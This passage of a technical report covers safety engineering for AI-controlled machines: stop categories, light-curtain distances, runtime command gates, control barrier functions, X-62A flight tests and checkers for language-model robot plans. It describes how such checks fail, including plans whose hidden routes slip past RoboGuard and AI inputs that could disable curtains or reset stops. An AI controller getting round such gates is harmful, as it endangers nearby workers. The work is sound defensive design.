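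Schneider Electric's *Definitions* says that STO costs less and responds faster than contactors. But STO leaves mains voltage in the drive, so it does not make the drive safe for an electrician to open. It also doesn't brake the motor. Schneider Electric notes that a holding brake takes some time to engage after the torque is removed, and that a vertical axis or a hanging load may need additional measures. If the arm is extended and holding a heavy casting, it sags until the brakes engage.

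### Stop categories

The standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. They differ in what happens to the power.

| Category | Definition | Example on the packing bench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Immediate removal of power from the motors | Someone presses the emergency stop, the contactors open and the brakes clamp the arm |
| 1 | A controlled stop under power, followed by removal of power | The packer breaks the light curtain, the drives brake the arm along its path, and STO then removes the torque |
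| 2 | A controlled stop, with power left on | The arm pauses in mid-air with a casting while the packer changes a crate |

A category 0 stop needs the least equipment to work, but it can strain the machine, and a heavy arm with weak brakes may travel further than it would if the drives slowed it down. A category 2 stop allows the quickest restart, but the motors can still move the arm, so the drive has to monitor the standstill. Stoeber, a drive manufacturer, calls this function safe operating stop. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1.

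In a category 1 stop, an AI-controlled arm may fail to slow down, or may even speed up, if the learned policy or the ordinary motion software does the braking. The stop is still independent if the safety controller removes the torque after a fixed delay, but the arm can move under power until then. At 1.5 metres per second, it travels 0.75 metres during a half-second delay. ManualsLib's *Safety application examples*, from a manual for ABB controllers, describes a category 1 stop in which the safety program checks whether the drive stops within a set time. A drive that also monitors deceleration can remove the torque as soon as the arm fails to slow down as planned.

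All of this assumes that a machine without power is safe. *Sichere Antriebssteuerungen mit Frequenzumrichtern* (Werner, Zilligen et al., 2018), a German guide to safe drive controls, states this assumption for all its example circuits and gives separate advice on loads that have to be held up. A walking humanoid robot is a harder case because it falls over without power.

### Latching and reset

A packer who steps through the light curtain to pick up a dropped casting interrupts the beams for less than a second. If the arm restarted as soon as the beams were clear, it would move with the packer standing next to it. The stop therefore latches, meaning the outputs stay off after the trigger has gone, until somebody resets the safety function by hand. That person must check that nobody is in the danger area.

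The current edition of ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safeguards, treats reset and start buttons as controls that can immediately increase the risk. Where a person can get completely inside the safeguarded space, designers must work out how far someone inside could reach towards such a button and place it out of range. This keeps the packer from resetting the arm while standing beside it.

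According to PLCnext, Phoenix Contact's automation platform, ISO 13849-1 specifies that a reset takes effect when the button's signal turns off, not when it turns on. A short circuit that keeps the signal on permanently therefore does not trigger a reset. PLCnext's own emergency stop block resets when the signal turns on, so designers who want to follow the standard have to add a separate reset block.

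Resetting should not by itself start the machine. In Siemens's guard-door example, the operator closes and locks the door, presses the acknowledgement button to clear the fault, and then presses start. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* leaves the need for a separate start command to the risk analysis.

A manual reset every time the packer reaches into a crate would be tiresome, and people are tempted to bypass tiresome safeguards. Siemens allows an automatic restart when a door closes if nobody can be in the danger area at that moment, as with a hatch too small to climb through. The same reasoning can apply to a light curtain in front of a bench, as long as the packer can reach through the curtain but not stand behind it.

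### Adding up a reference chain

A stop path fails if detection, evaluation or reaction fails, so their dangerous failure rates add up. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* reproduces the figures from a Siemens example of an emergency stop with a fail-safe S7-1500 controller, calculated under both machinery standards:

| Part of the chain | Components | PFH under ISO 13849-1 | PFH under IEC 62061 |
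|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency stop button with two contacts | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation | Safety controller, input module, output module | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two contactors, category 0 stop | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | about 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

The evaluation figure consists of 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the controller, 1 × 10⁻⁹ for the input module and 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the output module. The total of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years of continuous running, or one in about 15 years across a fleet of a thousand arms. PL e, the highest level, requires a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is about 14 times the total.

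The results under ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 differ by a factor of five for the same pair of contactors. This is probably because the common-cause fraction β is 0.02 in ISO 13849-1 and 0.1 in the IEC 62061 calculation.

The gap is far larger for the switch that keeps the guard door locked. Siemens calculates 2.29 × 10⁻⁷ per hour under ISO 13849-1 and 2.50 × 10⁻¹⁰ under IEC 62061, a factor of more than 900. The manufacturer's data imply a mean time to dangerous failure of about 45,700 years, but ISO 13849-1 allows only 100 years to be credited for this single-channel design. These figures can place a design in a certain band, but they don't measure how often the parts fail, and comparing two products by the second digit is pointless.

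The Siemens total also leaves out the brakes that hold the arm once the power is off, the chance that nobody presses the button in time, and systematic faults such as a wrong setting. A designer who replaces the button with a light curtain has to recalculate the detection part with the curtain's data.

### How far away the light curtain must be

Even a stop path that never fails is useless if the packer's hand reaches the arm before the arm has stopped. The minimum separation distance between the light curtain and the hazard zone is

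S = K·T + C

K is the speed at which a person approaches. T is the time from when the beams are interrupted to when the dangerous motion ends. C allows for how far a hand can pass between the beams before the curtain detects it. For a curtain that reliably detects objects of diameter d, where d is at most 40 millimetres, C is 8(d − 14) millimetres. If d is 30 millimetres, C is 128 millimetres.

Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains the rule for K in the current edition, published in 2024. The designer starts with 2,000 millimetres per second, the speed of a reaching arm. If S then comes to more than 500 millimetres, the designer may recalculate with 1,600, the walking speed, but must not go below 500. For a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, the first calculation gives 2,000 × 0.3 + 128 = 728 millimetres. That is more than 500, so the designer may use

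S = 1,600 × 0.3 + 128 = 608 millimetres

With a stopping time of 0.2 seconds, the same steps would give 528 and then 448 millimetres, and the designer would have to round up to 500.

The 2024 edition writes the formula as S = K·T + D_DS + Z. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), from the German statutory accident insurers, explains that D_DS is the largest of the distances a person can reach over, through or under the detection zone. Z covers extras such as measurement errors. The answer of 608 millimetres is still correct if nobody can reach further over or under the curtain than through it, and if no extras apply. DGUV also works out the distance for three camera systems that monitor a volume around a robot, with the same stopping time:

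| Device | K·T | Reaching distance | Z | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain, detects 30 mm | 480 mm | 128 mm | 0 | 608 mm |
| 3D system, detects 55 mm | 480 mm | 388 mm | 105 mm | 973 mm |
| 3D system, detects 70 mm | 480 mm | 850 mm | 120 mm | 1,450 mm |
| 3D system, detects 200 mm | 480 mm | 850 mm | 250 mm | 1,580 mm |

The jump between 55 and 70 millimetres occurs because a system that detects only objects of 70 millimetres or more can miss a whole outstretched arm.

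A gap of 608 millimetres is also deep enough for an adult to stand in. If the bench fills the gap, the packer can only reach over the bench. If the gap is open floor, the packer can stand behind the curtain without interrupting any beam, so the arm needs a manual reset or a second sensor covering the gap.

T includes the delay of every component from the sensor to the mechanical stop. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* gives 11 milliseconds for its light curtain, up to 10 for the input module and up to 40 for the safety controller's program cycle. These add up to at most 61 milliseconds, which would leave about 240 of the 300 for the contactors or drives and the mechanical stop. A radio link would add further delay. Pilz says designers who measure T should use the highest of ten results.

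With an AI controller, those ten measurements have to use the worst motion that the drives allow, and the hazard zone has to include everywhere the arm and its load can reach, unless a safety function limits the speed or the range. A policy that normally moves at half speed might stop in 0.3 seconds, but take 0.5 seconds from full speed with the heaviest casting. If T is 0.5 seconds, the curtain has to be 928 millimetres away, so a curtain at 608 millimetres, the distance for 0.3 seconds, would be 320 millimetres too close.

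ISO 13855 (ISO, 2024) does not cover ejected materials, such as a thrown casting. It also does not consider people who run, jump or fall towards the machine, or children under 14.

### Where an AI controller may enter the chain

An AI controller can safely have an input to the stop path if the input can only take away the permission to move. In logical terms:

motion allowed = curtain clear AND button not pressed AND stop reset AND no stop request from the AI

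If the AI fails and never requests a stop, the other stop conditions still work as they did without it. If it requests a stop constantly, the arm stays still. This requires the AI computer to have its own input to the safety controller, isolated so that an electrical fault in the computer cannot feed current into the button's circuits.

Similarly, the robot in the humanoid work cell can stop itself when its laser sensor detects an obstacle, but the Siemens engineers who built the cell exclude this function from their safety calculation because they have not established its performance level, diagnostics or independence. An AI could likewise prevent injuries by recognising a stumbling packer sooner than a light curtain does, but the designer still could not move the curtain closer to the hazard.

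A stop request can harm people or the machine, though not the logic. A category 0 stop could drop a load held by an electromagnet, so an AI's request should usually trigger a controlled stop instead. Frequent switching also wears out mechanical parts. The figure of 45,700 years for the door switch is based on three operations a day. At 700 a day, about one every two minutes, the same calculation gives 196 years. An AI that often pauses the arm should do so through the ordinary control program and leave the contactors closed.

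The AI must not be able to replace a condition that would otherwise stop the machine. Suppose the light curtain keeps stopping the arm when crates pass through it, and an engineer has a vision model tell crates from people:

motion allowed = (curtain clear OR the AI sees only a crate) AND button not pressed AND stop reset

If the AI can disable a light curtain, a single failure to recognise a person removes the curtain's protection for that person. The same happens, less visibly, if the AI can choose which area a laser scanner monitors, raise a speed limit or shorten a delay in the safety controller.

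Resetting the stop is equally unsuitable for an AI. Suppose a camera model checks whether the area is empty and resets the stop 50 times a day. If someone is still inside one time in a thousand, and the model misses one such person in a hundred, the arm is released next to somebody about once in 2,000 days. That is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, nearly 3,000 times the failure rate of the whole Siemens chain. These inputs are invented, but a model would have to be extraordinarily accurate to close a gap that large.

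A designer who instead tries to qualify the model as part of the safety function has no established way to calculate its PFH if it permits motion or resets a stop. According to the certification company TÜV Rheinland, ISO 13849-1 does not rule out AI in the safety-related parts of a control system, but lacks the additional requirements that AI needs. DGUV Forum adds that the methods of ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 apply to AI systems only to a limited extent.

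An AI controller can still send motion commands as part of its normal operation, just as the ordinary program in the guard-door example produces a switch-on signal. But if it sends them continuously, the arm may move the instant the packer releases the reset button, without the separate start step that gives people time to step back. Requiring a person to press start after every manual reset prevents this.

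## Checking and refusing commands before the machine acts

The refusal path uses a command gate, placed between the AI controller and the drives so that every motion command has to pass through it.

The gate receives each command together with measurements of the machine's state, such as joint positions, speeds and the distance to the nearest person. It works out what the command would do and compares the result with its rules. A harmless command goes through unchanged. Otherwise the gate can block, limit or replace it:

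| Output | Example | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The policy commands the gripper to open in mid-swing, and the gate withholds the command | The machine needs a defined behaviour when no command arrives |
| Limit | The policy requests 1.8 metres per second, and the gate passes on 1.0 | Slowing one joint alone changes the arm's path, so all joints have to slow by the same factor |
| Replace | The policy drives a vehicle towards a person, and the gate sends a braking command instead | The replacement has to be safe from the machine's present state |

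The gate has to check where the machine will end up as well as the size of each command, because ten permitted moves of five centimetres towards the packer add up to half a metre.

Aerospace engineers call this kind of design runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a function that takes the machine's state and a desired command and returns the actual command. Its first objective is to keep the machine within its safety limits, and its second is to keep the actual command as close to the desired one as the first allows. The function does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers need not verify it again when they change that controller. This is a large advantage when the controller is a learned policy that its developers retrain every few weeks. Engineers do need to verify the function again when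 the machine itself changes, because a heavier gripper, for example, changes how quickly the arm can stop.

### From hazards to rules

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) shows one way to derive the gate's rules. Negri heads a robot safety group at Amazon Robotics and presented the example at an MIT workshop in March 2026. The example is a warehouse robot that works among people, carrying goods between storage and picking stations at up to 2.0 metres per second. It uses a neural network to interpret data from its camera and lidar (laser distance sensor).

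System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the losses to avoid and works back to the commands that could cause them. One loss is the robot injuring or killing a worker, and one hazard that could lead to it is the robot moving fast near people. To prevent that hazard, one rule limits the robot to 1.0 metre per second within two metres of a person and 0.5 metres per second within one metre. A second rule is that the robot's distance from any person must always exceed its braking distance.

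The analyst then considers how each control action could be unsafe. A command to slow down might never come, or might slow the robot only to 1.5 metres per second. A stop command might come too late. A command to resume might come too soon, with a person still 0.8 metres away, because the AI's detection confidence has risen again. Negri also lists a stop that lasts too long, which wastes working time.

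Many of the causes Negri then looks for involve no broken component. Another robot may drive past and hide a person from the lidar for 67 milliseconds, or workers may wear yellow vests unlike the clothing in the training data. A warehouse may run 50 robots on a system designed for 20, which raises the control system's delay from 22 to 180 milliseconds. Such cases lead to measurable requirements. For example, when the system detects a person within braking distance, the stop command must follow within 100 milliseconds in 95% of cases and within 150 milliseconds in all cases.

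These figures are targets for a framework that is still in development. When Negri presented it, a planned pilot with ten robots had no date. One weakness is that the AI perception has to detect hazards in at least 98% of 50,000 test scenarios, so it could miss them in 1,000 scenarios and still pass. The speed rule simply compares two numbers, but one of them, the distance to a person, comes from a neural network.

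### Acting while the backup can still recover

A vehicle's stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. At 2 m/s with brakes that deliver 2 m/s², the braking itself takes one metre. A reaction time of 0.1 seconds adds 0.2 metres, for a total of 1.2 metres. With 0.5 seconds the total is 2.0 metres. As with the light curtain, the reaction time covers every delay in the chain, and for a gate that includes the interval between two checks.

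These distances assume that the person stands still. Someone walking towards the vehicle at 1.6 m/s covers another 1.76 metres during the 1.1 seconds the vehicle takes to stop, so the gate would have to act at almost three metres, or at 4.4 metres with the slower reaction.

A gate that acts only after the vehicle breaks a rule is therefore too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, so it is still in an allowed state, but no driver or computer can prevent the crash. They call a state "safe" only if the machine's brakes and motors can keep it within its limits from then on. The gate also has to act early to enforce Negri's speed rule. A robot with the brakes above and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds has to start slowing at 2.95 metres from a person to be down to 1.0 m/s at two metres.

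The best-known design built on this idea is the Simplex architecture. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes its current form. A high-performance learned controller runs the machine while a monitor watches it, and a switch hands control to a verified safe controller when the monitor detects unsafe behaviour. The safe controller can be much simpler than the learned one because it does not have to do the machine's normal work. For the warehouse robot, it may only have to brake in a straight line.

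At every check, the monitor must confirm that the backup could still recover even if the learned controller sent its worst possible commands until the next check. If the monitor can't confirm this, the switch to the backup must happen immediately. The designer must also decide when to return control to the learned controller. If control returns as soon as the margin recovers, the vehicle may lurch back and forth between the two controllers, so some designs latch the switch, like the emergency stop.

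### A neural controller with a conventional backup

*Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control* (Heydari Shahna and Mattila, 2025) describes a test of this type of design on a 6,000-kilogram wheeled vehicle. Each side of the vehicle has its own neural network, trained on a million pairs of measurements. The network only converts the desired wheel speed on its side into a speed for the electric motor, which drives the wheels through a hydraulic system.

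Two monitoring layers compare the measured wheel speed with the desired one. If the difference exceeds a first limit, which settles at 0.02 m/s after the start, a latched switch replaces the neural network with a conventional adaptive controller for the rest of the run. If the difference then exceeds a wider limit of about 0.04 m/s, the shutdown layer stops the software from sending motor commands.

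In the first experiment, the neural controller drove a circle with a six-metre radius for 200 seconds and stayed within its limit. In the second, the conventional controller drove the same circle less accurately, but it stayed within the wider limit even when the researchers added 8% to the motor commands as a disturbance. The third experiment combined the two controllers on an S-shaped path. About 82 seconds into the run, the researchers added 15% to the motor commands. The neural controller's error then exceeded the first limit, and the conventional controller took over. The speed on the left side wavered between 0.14 and 0.17 m/s for a few seconds, and the vehicle completed the path.

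The handover therefore worked at very low speed and with a moderate disturbance. None of the three experiments triggered the shutdown, so they did not test that layer.

All the layers also share hardware. They get their wheel speeds from the same sensors through one embedded computer, and both controllers act through the same motor command, power electronics and hydraulics. Suppose someone enters a wrong wheel diameter, so that every measured speed is 20% too low. At a desired speed of 0.17 m/s, the neural controller, which does not use the measurement, still drives at about 0.17 m/s. The sensors show 0.136 m/s, and the apparent error trips the first limit. The conventional controller then takes over and speeds the wheels up until the sensors show 0.17 m/s. The backup would then make the vehicle less safe, because its true speed would be about 0.21 m/s and neither layer would detect a problem.

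The monitors would not protect a bystander either. If the navigation software steers the vehicle towards a person and the wheels turn at exactly the desired speed, the error is zero. A vehicle with this controller still needs a separate function that detects people and can stop the wheels without using the shared motor command.

### Control barrier functions

A switch that waits for the last possible moment has to brake at full force. Control barrier functions allow a gradual intervention. Let h be a safety margin that the filter calculates from the machine's state, positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and let ḣ be its rate of change. The filter accepts only commands for which

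ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where α is a function that is zero when h is zero and increases with h. In words, the margin may shrink, but more slowly the less of it remains, and once it reaches zero it may not shrink at all. A machine that starts with a positive margin and always meets this condition never leaves the safe region.

For a warehouse robot that has to stay one metre away from a standing person, h can be the distance d minus one metre. If the robot drives straight at the person, the margin shrinks at the robot's speed v. With the simple choice α(h) = h, in metres and seconds, the condition becomes

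v ≤ d − 1

The robot may drive at 2 m/s when it is three metres from the person, at 1 m/s from two metres and at 0.5 m/s from one and a half, and it comes to rest one metre away. This also satisfies both of Negri's speed limits. To follow the curve from 2 m/s, the robot has to decelerate at 2 m/s², the most the brakes in the earlier example can deliver. If the designer chose α(h) = 2h to save time, the robot could keep its full speed until it was two metres away, but would then have to decelerate at 4 m/s². The brakes can't do that, so the robot would exceed the formula's speed limit even though the formula appears to guarantee it. The designer also needs to allow for reaction time.

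Most such filters solve a small optimisation problem at every step to find the permitted command closest to the requested one. The hard part is finding a margin h that accounts for the limits of the brakes or motors. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter, Guardrails, that avoids working this out in advance. It simulates a fixed backup manoeuvre from the present state and takes the smallest margin along the predicted path. A positive result means the manoeuvre would still succeed if it started now.

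Guardrails also skips the optimisation and mixes two commands instead:

command = (1 − λ) × requested command + λ × backup command

with λ = e^(−βh) for positive margins, where β is a constant that the designer sets. Far from the limit λ is close to zero, and the pilot or AI has full control. At the limit λ is one, and the backup manoeuvre takes over completely. At 0.5 the aircraft receives the average of the two commands.

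### Flight tests on the X-62A

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experimental flight controls. They report that this was the first flight of a filter based on control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. The tests covered 14 test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. An AI can fly the X-62A, but in these tests a human pilot gave the commands, often under instructions to break the limits. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn.

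| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor (the g-force on the pilot) from 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The commands stayed within the limits, but the measured load exceeded them by fractions of a g |
| Altitude from 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | The aircraft stayed between them, with mild oscillation near the limits |
| A boundary in the airspace (a geofence) | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned and flew parallel to the boundary |
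| Geofence and altitude floor | Approached both at once in a shallow dive | The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up |
| Geofence, altitude floor and load factor | Tried repeatedly to break them during a ten-minute run | The aircraft respected the boundary and the floor, and the load again went slightly over |

The researchers count all 14 test points as successes despite the excess load. They explain that Guardrails limited only the commanded load, on the assumption that the aircraft would not overshoot it, but the real aircraft did. An extra margin would prevent this. The oscillation arose because λ kept rising and falling while the pilot pushed against the limit. A stronger intervention would reduce the oscillation but leave the pilot less control. Guardrails also began to act relatively far from the altitude floor. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which the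 filter did not prevent because it had no limit covering this.

A pilot who deliberately attacks the limits is a reasonable stand-in for an AI that sends bad commands, although software can change its commands much faster than a pilot can. The simplified model that predicts the backup turn treats the aircraft as a point mass and ignores wind, so the mathematical guarantee holds for the real aircraft only as far as the aircraft matches the model. Singletary runs 3Laws, a company that develops such safety filters for robots.

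The X-62A already had a cruder form of protection. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, its "safety trips" date from the late 1990s and monitor over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. The Air Force did not change this system when it let AI fly the aircraft in late 2022, and it was still in place for a dogfight between an AI and a human pilot in September 2023. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told the outlet that things still look bad for a moment after a trip and then slowly improve. He also said the risk in each of these tests was no greater than in normal F-16 flying.

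For an AI controller, the old trips are arguably the more useful precedent. They allowed engineers to fly what Gray called "completely unproven robots" without first proving anything about them. However, the trips hand control to a trained pilot, and a packing bench has no equivalent, so the backup there has to make the machine safe on its own.

### The cost of needless interventions

Ordinary F-16s carry a gate called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier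 Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) cites a total of eight pilots and seven aircraft saved between the system's introduction in November 2014 and 2019.

The designers ranked the system's requirements: first do no harm, then do not interfere with the pilot, then prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because the system runs on every flight and almost no flight needs it. Altunkaya and Özkol explain that doing no harm means the recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or put it into uncontrollable flight, and that the pilot must be able to intervene. A system that broke this rule could destroy aircraft that were in no danger. The second requirement protects the pilot's trust. If the system often takes control during low flying, pilots will switch it off, and then it can't prevent collisions.

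Engineers call an unnecessary or premature intervention a nuisance. Altunkaya and Özkol define a nuisance-free recovery as one that uses the strongest manoeuvre allowed and starts so late that the aircraft just touches a set buffer above the ground. This gives the pilot as much time as possible to pull up first. In simulation, their design prevented 849 of 850 collisions without nuisance activations.

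Acting late leaves less margin for error. If the vehicle in the braking example waits until it is exactly 1.2 metres from the obstacle and its brakes deliver 1.6 m/s² instead of 2, it needs 1.45 metres to stop and hits the obstacle. Guardrails makes the opposite trade-off by starting a smooth intervention early.

A gate that checks commands continuously can interrupt work often even if its error rate is small. At ten checks a second, it handles 288,000 commands in an eight-hour shift. If it wrongly blocks one in 10,000, it interrupts the work about 29 times. In *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization*, the thesis that includes the heavy-vehicle experiments, Heydari Shahna (2025) similarly criticizes barrier-based shutdowns for stopping the machine at every violation, whether or not it is dangerous. The switch to a conventional controller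 was meant to avoid this.

Designers of AI-controlled machines should not copy the F-16's order of priorities unchanged. The F-16's system defers to the pilot because a conscious pilot is usually right. There is not the same reason to defer to a learned policy, and stopping a robot arm unnecessarily normally only wastes time. Preventing injury can therefore rank above not interfering, as long as unnecessary stops are rare enough that factory workers don't bypass the command check.

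### Checking the plans of language models

A language model's plan is a list of steps, such as "go to the laboratory" and "inspect the sensor", so a gate at this level has to check words instead of speeds. One such checker, RoboGuard, represents the robot's surroundings as a graph of places and the connections between them. It uses a language model to turn general safety rules into specific ones for those surroundings, such as "never enter the construction area". A conventional program then compares each planned step with these rules.

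Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *GARV*, found a gap in this method. A plan may contain only the step "go to the laboratory", while the shortest route runs through the forbidden construction area. The navigation software chooses the route after the check, so the forbidden area never appears in the plan. The researchers wrote 12 plans with a hidden danger of this kind, and RoboGuard's checker accepted all 12. It correctly accepted 14 harmless plans and rejected two that named the forbidden area.

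They also ran 14 cases in which a language-model planner called SPINE wrote the plans and RoboGuard generated the rules. RoboGuard produced the right rule every time. Its checker blocked two dangerous plans, passed two other dangerous plans because of hidden routes, and accepted five safe ones. It reached no verdict in the remaining five cases because it could not read the format SPINE used to describe inspections. A gate in a real robot would have to treat such an error as a refusal, for the same reason that a cut wire has to stop the arm.

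GARV, the researchers' remedy, expands each step into the places the robot will pass through and applies the same rules to the full route. This exposed all 12 hidden dangers, and the rule check still took under a millisecond on average. All the tests were offline, on fixed maps, with no robot. GARV also depends on the map being current, so if somebody moves the construction fence and nobody updates the map, it will approve a route through the site. Zheng and colleagues point out that perception errors carry over into any symbolic description of a scene, and recommend that perception software report uncertain results as "unknown".

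Even a good check can fail if it comes too early, because software that fills in details afterward can reintroduce the danger. The last check therefore has to come after the software has made its final decision. For a robot arm, that means checking the motion commands themselves, even if another program has already approved the plan.

Some researchers use a second learned model for this. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that examines the camera images, the instruction and a short sequence of proposed motions, and estimates whether the motions are valid. If it judges them invalid, the robot's policy has to propose new ones. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of handling tasks, the checker let 2% of invalid actions through and raised the average success rate from 30.8% to 37.6%. It helps the robot complete more tasks, but that miss rate makes it a poor safeguard for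 people. The check also takes about 184 milliseconds, in which a vehicle at 2 m/s covers 37 centimetres. And because the checker reuses the visual features of a large pretrained model, a policy built on the same model may make the same errors.

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, use a small neural network rather than the large model to choose the robot's motion. The large model interprets the images and instructions and sends the small network a short list of numbers. The small network also receives simple safety measurements, such as eleven lidar distances. It has only two layers of 32 units, so a verification program can search for situations in which it chooses a safe action whatever numbers the large model sends. These situations made up 78.9% of the possible inputs in the main indoor simulation. In the rest, a runtime filter checks the action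 and replaces it if it breaks a rule.

On a real wheeled robot, the policy collided in 27.8% of runs without the filter and in none of 18 runs with it. The robot reached its goal in 61.1% of runs either way. With only 18 runs, the true collision rate with the filter could still be as high as 15% at 95% confidence. The verification is also statistical and allows a small share of inputs to be wrongly certified. In one simulation, the filter reduced the success rate from 80.1% to 68.2%. Still, this is the most promising of the learned designs for a command gate, because a hallucination in the large model cannot change the lidar readings.

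### Hazards that a simple gate can express

Corsi and colleagues name the limit of their method themselves. It cannot express the rule that a robot should not put a glass near the edge of a table, because lidar distances do not identify a glass. A simple gate can handle a hazard when a few reliable measurements mark the boundary between safe and dangerous:

| Hazard | Possible rule | What the gate needs |
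|---|---|---|
| The arm strikes the packer at speed | The speed limit falls with distance | Distance to the nearest object, arm speed |
| The arm throws a casting | The gripper stays closed above a set arm speed | Joint speeds, gripper position |
| A reactor overheats | No more heating above a set temperature | Temperature |
| A vehicle enters a closed area | No motion that would cross the boundary | Position, a current map |
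| The robot puts a glass where it will fall | No glass within ten centimetres of an edge | Recognition of the glass, the table and its edge |
| The robot hands over a knife blade first | The handle points towards the person | Recognition of the knife, its direction and the person |

The last two rules are easy to write but hard to apply. They need measurements that only a model that interprets the scene can supply, so for these rules the gate is no more reliable than that model.

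Designers can often use a stricter rule that doesn't require the robot to recognize objects. Negri's speed limits apply near people, so the robot has to distinguish people from shelves. If it slowed down near every object, it would need only a distance sensor, but it would work more slowly in narrow aisles. Similarly, designers don't need a rule about knives or glasses for an arm that never carries them.

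A gate can also handle the case of the pinned hand from the start of this report, even if it measures only joint positions and torques and so cannot distinguish a hand from a crate. It can limit how hard the arm presses on anything, and it can always let the arm retreat slowly along the path it arrived by.

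## When the network fails or cannot be trusted

A light curtain, stop button or command gate may be some distance from the drives that have to react to it. Its signal then often travels over the same network as the AI's commands and camera images. The claim that such a stop is "independent of the network" can mean three different things. To find out which one applies, an engineer can unplug the network while the machine is moving:

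| Type of stop | Example | Unplug the network | Then press the stop button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network-free | Wires connect the button to a safety relay beside the arm | The arm keeps moving | The arm stops |
| Stop on loss | The button's signal crosses a network, and the drives stop if messages cease | The arm stops | The arm is already at standstill |
| Network-dependent | A button in a phone app sends a stop command | The arm keeps moving | Nothing happens |

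A network-dependent stop can be a useful extra for a supervisor halting fifty robots from a control room, but a designer can't count it as protection. A stop with its own radio link is easy to overrate because the link is separate from the AI's network, but the stop still fails whenever that link fails.

Some stops that look network-free may be stop-on-loss stops. In the Siemens emergency stop example, the button connects to an input module, which sends its signal to the safety controller as data. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, the controller's failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour includes its safety communication.

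### A black-channel message, step by step

To stop on loss, the receiver has to distinguish a good message from a missing, late or damaged one. Engineers usually treat the network as a black channel, which means that they trust nothing about it and leave all error detection to the safety devices at its two ends. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016) explains a widely used protocol of this kind. A PROFIsafe message travels inside an ordinary network message, over copper, glass fibre or radio. If the light curtain on the packing bench sends such messages to a safety controller, the steps are:

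1. The curtain writes its state into the message, for example 1 for clear and 0 for interrupted. If the controller later finds an error, it uses 0 instead of the received value, so an error leads to a stop.
2. The message gets the next number in a sequence. On a simple cable, a single bit that alternates between 0 and 1 would be enough. PROFIsafe uses 32 bits because switches can store messages and release them later, and half of all old messages would have the right bit by chance.
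3. A codename identifies the connection, so that the controller can't mistake the curtain at the next bench for this one.
4. The curtain calculates a 32-bit checksum and attaches it. The controller repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ.
5. The controller restarts a watchdog timer whenever a valid message with a new number arrives. If the timer runs out, the controller reacts as if someone had interrupted the curtain.

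In PROFIsafe, both ends generate the same series of sequence numbers, starting from a value that depends on the codename. They include the current number in the checksum calculation but don't transmit it. An old message or one from the wrong light curtain therefore fails the checksum test, as a damaged one does.

| Error | Example | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A message disappears in an overloaded switch | Watchdog |
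| Delay | "Clear" arrives a second late | Watchdog |
| Repetition | A switch sends an old "clear" again | Sequence number |
| Corruption | Interference from a motor turns a 0 into a 1 | Checksum |
| Wrong sender | "Clear" comes from the curtain at the next bench | Codename |

The curtain must also hold its stop signal for at least two message numbers, or a hand that passes through very quickly could go unnoticed.

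A damaged message can still match its checksum by accident. The OPC Foundation, which publishes a related protocol called OPC UA Safety, gives a probability of at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each error. Its protocol also makes the safety function practically unusable if the network produces more than one error in 6, 60 or 600 minutes, depending on the SIL. At the most permissive limit of ten errors an hour, undetected errors occur at a rate of at most

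10 × 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

The rate is a hundred times lower at one error in 600 minutes. For PROFIsafe, the corresponding rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, less than 1% of the SIL 3 limit for the whole safety function.

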